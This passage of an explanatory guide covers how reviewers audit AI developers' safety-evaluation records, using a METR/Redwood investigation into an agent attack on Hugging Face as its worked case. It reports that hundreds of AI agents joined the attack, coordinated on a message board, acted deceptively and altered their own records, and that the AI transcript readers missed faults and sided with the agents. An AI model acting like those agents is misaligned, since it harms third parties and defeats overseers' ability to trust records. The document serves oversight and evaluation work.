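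OpenAI disputed this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust, but didn't specify what the researchers had done.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Talking to METR may have been part of Korbak's job, but he may still have shared something OpenAI's rules didn't allow. Either way, employees now have a good reason to consult a lawyer before answering a reviewer's request for a document.

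An access agreement can make this less likely to happen again. The model clause protects employees who answer questions in an interview, but not those who hand over files. The clause could name the staff who may share records, specify the secure system they must use, and forbid the developer from punishing anyone who uses that system in good faith to share records within the agreed scope. An employee who sent files from a private email account would not have this protection.

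## How to review the underlying evidence

Once reviewers have agreed on their terms of access, they still have to turn the records into a finding. When a developer announces that outsiders had deep access to its systems, readers can easily mistake that for a result. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the US think tank Brookings, makes this distinction in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. The distinction seems right, because two reviewers could spend the same week with the same files and only one of them might look for anything that could prove the developer wrong.

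A careful review takes eight steps: specify the claim being reviewed, list the records that should exist, check that they are all there, draw a sample, read and rescore it, test the records' integrity, question staff, and state what remains unknown.

The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident is probably the fullest public example of reviewing underlying evidence. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, describes their method in unusual detail, including their mistakes.

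### Fix the claim

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one of Batalis's examples, a laboratory test shows that treated cells contain less of a protein, and the paper claims that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. But the cells might be breaking the protein down faster. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend similar questions to policymakers. They describe how people use GPQA, a respected science benchmark, to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning abilities.

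In the hypothetical virology case, the developer measured how often the released model succeeded with ordinary tools, and claimed that the model was below a danger threshold. The measurement supports the claim only if an attacker couldn't get much better results from the model. The reviewer should write down this assumption and the rules for counting refusals and broken runs before opening any files. Otherwise both sides will be tempted to adjust the claim or the rules to fit the data.

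METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

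The first six resemble questions that METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier list: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem.

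These are good questions for finding out what happened, but none addresses whether OpenAI acted responsibly. A body reviewing a safety claim needs to ask at least one question whose answer could count against the developer.

OpenAI also set the dates the evidence covered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. Apollo Research traces the incident to a much earlier stage of development, so the investigators could describe what the agents did that week but not how they came to behave that way.

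### List the records that should exist

The reviewer should write this list before seeing what the developer has supplied, because a well-organised folder looks complete even if records are missing. What belongs on the list depends on how the test works. Every run uses computing time, so somebody has a bill or a scheduling log. Each run also produces a transcript and a grade, and if the agent could reach a network, there should be traffic logs. A decision about a threshold usually leaves a meeting note or at least an email.

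The reviewer then marks each item as received, missing, refused or never created. Refused items are easy to confuse with items that were never created. For example, a developer that ran no monitor during a test has no alerts to hand over, which is a finding about the monitoring rather than a refusal.

METR's version of this list was very useful. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for the broader data it would need to be confident it had seen all the relevant activity. METR was willing to go ahead without the data if it could describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. Ten days later, when OpenAI had collected more transcripts, METR sent a new request based on the same proposal, and OpenAI could provide most of the data it asked for.

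### Check completeness

A reviewer can test for missing records by taking entries from one source and looking for them in another. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had posted on a shared message board, so the records should have included the transcript of every agent that posted.

On the second visit, METR drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. It could trace only three of the 15 to an author in its set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

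OpenAI had chosen those 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a much simpler rule and supplied every transcript of the relevant test from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. There were 1,196 of these, some of which were also in the first set, so METR had about 1,300 transcripts altogether.

METR's appendix shows how the conclusions changed as the data improved:

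| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; about 150,000 board entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | More time, and answers about how it had put the data together | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
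| 15–16 August | The 1,196 transcripts | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and which agents wrote and read which messages |

On the last visit, the investigators also learned that a word used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. More time with the first set of transcripts might not have revealed this, because most of the relevant ones weren't in it.

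METR then repeated the tracing test on the larger set. It matched 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author, but couldn't trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This is a reasonable best estimate, but one miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7 per cent of the activity coming from other agents, which would leave METR's set responsible for only just over 95 per cent.

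Nearly every agent had a transcript, but about 10 per cent of those agents' activity was missing, so a reviewer should report both the share of agents with transcripts and the share of activity missing.

The same method works for an ordinary evaluation. The reviewer can draw 100 jobs from the computing schedule and look for each one in the index of runs. If 50 jobs are in the schedule but not in the index, the reviewer has probably found an exploratory session.

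### Draw the sample

Suppose that a share *p* of all the transcripts contain a certain fault, such as a wrong grade. A transcript drawn at random is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer draws *n* transcripts independently, the probability that all of them are free of it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, the reviewer must bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

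(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one transcript with the fault, a reviewer needs a random sample of 299 transcripts if 1 per cent of them contain it (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up). If 0.1 per cent contain it, the reviewer needs 2,995.

This assumes that the reader notices every fault. If the reader notices a fault only with probability *s*, the chance of finding one in a given transcript is *s* × *p*, which replaces *p* in the formula. At a true rate of 1 per cent, a reader who misses one fault in five (*s* = 0.8) needs 373 transcripts.

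| Share of transcripts with the fault | Needed if the reader misses nothing | Needed if the reader misses one case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The formula also works in reverse. If the reviewer reads 100 random transcripts and finds no problems, the highest plausible rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent, so a set of 10,000 transcripts could still contain about 300 problems. Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts read gives nearly the same rate and is easier to calculate. If the reviewer misses one case in five, the limit rises to about 3.7 per cent.

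The reviewer can read fewer transcripts when the set is small, because each one is a noticeable share of the whole. If ten transcripts in a set of 1,000 contain the fault, reading 258 is enough. The hypothetical virology test has only 250 runs, so the reviewer should read them all.

More often, the formula overstates the strength of the evidence, because runs of the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. If a developer ran ten tasks 1,000 times each and the grader mishandles one, a random sample of 299 transcripts will almost certainly include that task. But if the developer supplied transcripts from only three of the ten tasks, the reviewer could read thousands and never see the one the grader mishandles. The reviewer should draw from every task and, where results cluster by task, judge the strength of the evidence more by the number of tasks than by the number of runs.

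#### Why a chosen sample doesn't count

The calculation depends on every transcript having the same chance of selection. If the developer chooses the transcripts, the chance of selecting a faulty one no longer depends on how common the fault is. A developer with 10,000 transcripts, half of them faulty, could still hand over 299 good ones. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer asked for "typical" runs will naturally skip those that crashed or look strange, and the faults are likely to be in those runs.

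A chosen sample can also overstate misbehaviour. OpenAI's first set for METR consisted of transcripts with signs of the intrusion, so any rate of misbehaviour calculated from it would have been too high for the test as a whole. The 1,196 transcripts covered nearly all the agents that used the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's finding that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack therefore doesn't show how a typical agent in the test behaved.

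For a random draw to be convincing, the developer should fix the index of runs before the reviewer generates the random numbers. If the reviewer also picks out suspicious runs, the reviewer should keep them separate from the random sample, because including them would distort the rate estimated from that sample. The suspicious runs may still contain the most important finding of the review.

### Read and rescore

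At least two people should grade each disputed run without seeing the original grade or each other's. They should classify every run as a valid success, an invalid success, a failure, a refusal or a broken run, then recalculate the result. Correcting only one type of error can make the result less accurate than correcting none, as in the earlier example of 200 hacking attempts.

People can read full transcripts of short tests but not of long agent runs. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Reading 299 transcripts of that length would take one person more than seven working years. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long.

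The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. For each type of behaviour, the model went through every transcript, listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up the results. The investigators also read selected passages themselves. METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

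The AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One failed to point out that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive, and a second reader, asked to check, suggested that the first had been too harsh.

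The results also depended heavily on the instructions. One type of behaviour appeared in at least 20 per cent of the agents when the AI reader interpreted the definition narrowly, and in about half under looser definitions. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The AI readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve full searches.

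GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The analysis may be honest, but it would be more convincing if someone repeated part of it without using that model.

A reviewer who uses AI readers should measure how many faults they miss. Experts can prepare 50 transcripts with known faults and mix them with clean ones. If the AI finds 40 of the 50, its detection rate is about 80 per cent, and the reviewer can use the 373 figure. But with only 50 test cases, the true rate could be as low as 66 per cent, which would raise that figure to about 450. The prepared faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, so people should read a random sample of the transcripts the AI passed as clean.

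A second model from a different developer would help against shared bias. The company under review may not want to send its transcripts to a rival, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Test the records' integrity

A complete set of records can still be inaccurate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had altered some of the records, and METR couldn't rule out other changes it hadn't noticed.

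The best check is to compare the transcripts with a record that neither the model nor the team running the test could edit, such as network logs kept by the security department or bills from a cloud provider. If a transcript shows an agent waiting for ten minutes and the network log shows heavy traffic during that time, at least one of them is wrong. A developer can make later changes easy to detect by storing a hash of each transcript as soon as the run ends, though this won't help if the transcript was already false by then.

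Reviewers have to test their own reconstructions in the same way. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions, which METR used to check its method. The sample was small, but without it the investigators would have relied on an untested timeline.

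OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

### Question staff

Interviews work best after some reading, when the reviewer knows enough to ask about particular runs. But a few questions should come early, especially about how the developer put the records together. METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI about the agents' behaviour and how the data was put together. OpenAI didn't explain how it had chosen the first 285 transcripts until the second visit. An earlier answer might have saved the investigators several days of work on a set that contained less than a third of the activity.

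Useful questions are specific and hard to answer with a policy statement:

- Which runs did you leave out, and who decided?
- What result would have changed your mind about the threshold?
- If you wanted to prove this claim wrong, which file would you open first?
- Did anyone on the team disagree with the conclusion?

The reviewer should put the same question to two people separately and then look for a record that confirms the answer. Until the reviewer finds one, the answer is only a statement by the developer. METR handled this well by attributing points it couldn't check to OpenAI, including the statement that the main model was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release.

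### State what remains unknown

A finding should include its own limits, in numbers where possible. For a large evaluation it might read like this:

> We drew 299 of 12,000 transcripts at random and found no wrong grades. In our tests, readers missed one error in five. Allowing for that, the share of wrong grades is probably below 1.3 per cent. We did not receive the network logs, and we could not rerun the 40 attempts that the model refused. We examined only this version of the model.

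METR discusses the limits of its work at greater length than many system cards discuss theirs. It reports that its data omitted some communication between agents and parts of transcripts. It expects that its AI readers made more errors than have been found. It marks which experiments it couldn't repeat on the final data and explains that it couldn't query the main model. It didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the claims in it.

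The terms allowed METR to describe the general scope and conditions of its work, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

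### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that nobody should call this work independent. OpenAI asked for the review, set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the records, could redact the report and decided whether the investigators could come back. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it $400,000 of free model use. Some critics compare this unfavourably with air-crash investigations, where a public body can demand the evidence and publish its conclusions.

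The wider field faces the same doubts. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the field's science and independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the evaluators' own standard can't deal with the pressure to keep future access, since evaluators may worry that they won't be invited back after a harsh report. METR had future access at stake, since its November agreement with OpenAI came less than three months after the report appeared.

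METR says it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigation does not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, published three weeks later, which requires full editorial control. It does somewhat better on a scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit. CDT (2025) describes medium independence as verification by a credible actor who is reasonably disinterested in the result, and METR probably fits that description.

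The report is good evidence about what the agents did, even though the critics are right about the terms. It contains a great deal that embarrasses OpenAI, and METR's written complaints about missing data led the company to supply more. It is also more detailed than OpenAI's own account. Forlini notes that METR and Redwood published 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, and that OpenAI left out the specific prompt it had given the agents. The report is not evidence that OpenAI responded well or that the problem is fixed, because the investigators had agreed not to examine either. Readers can rely on it a good deal for the seven questions.

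### Signs that a review has gone wrong

Some problems are visible from a reviewer's report or working notes, even to people who can't see the records:

- **The claim has changed.** The developer started with "the model can't do this" and ended with "we found no evidence that it can", and nobody recorded when the wording changed.
- **The totals don't match.** The system card reports 100 runs, the index lists 250 and the computing bill would cover 400.
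- **Nobody can explain how the sample was drawn.** The reviewer gives the number of transcripts but not the rule for choosing them, or gives a fault rate for transcripts that the developer picked.
- **New data keep changing the conclusion.** METR's report changed substantially after each visit. If the latest batch of records still produces surprises, the reviewer should ask for more before drawing a firm conclusion.
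- **The corrections all favour one side.** A reviewer who finds only missed successes, or only false ones, may have been looking for just one of them.
- **Nobody has checked the AI readers.** The reviewer reports that a model searched every transcript, but not how many known cases it missed.
- **Every interview sounds the same.** Several employees give the same explanation in nearly the same words, or only managers are available.
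- **The list of unknowns is empty.** A reviewer who had a few days, a fixed scope and somebody else's records will always have some. If the report lists none, either the reviewer didn't look for them or someone removed them.
- **The developer claims more than the reviewer found.** It cites a review of one test as proof that the model is safe, and the reviewer doesn't object.
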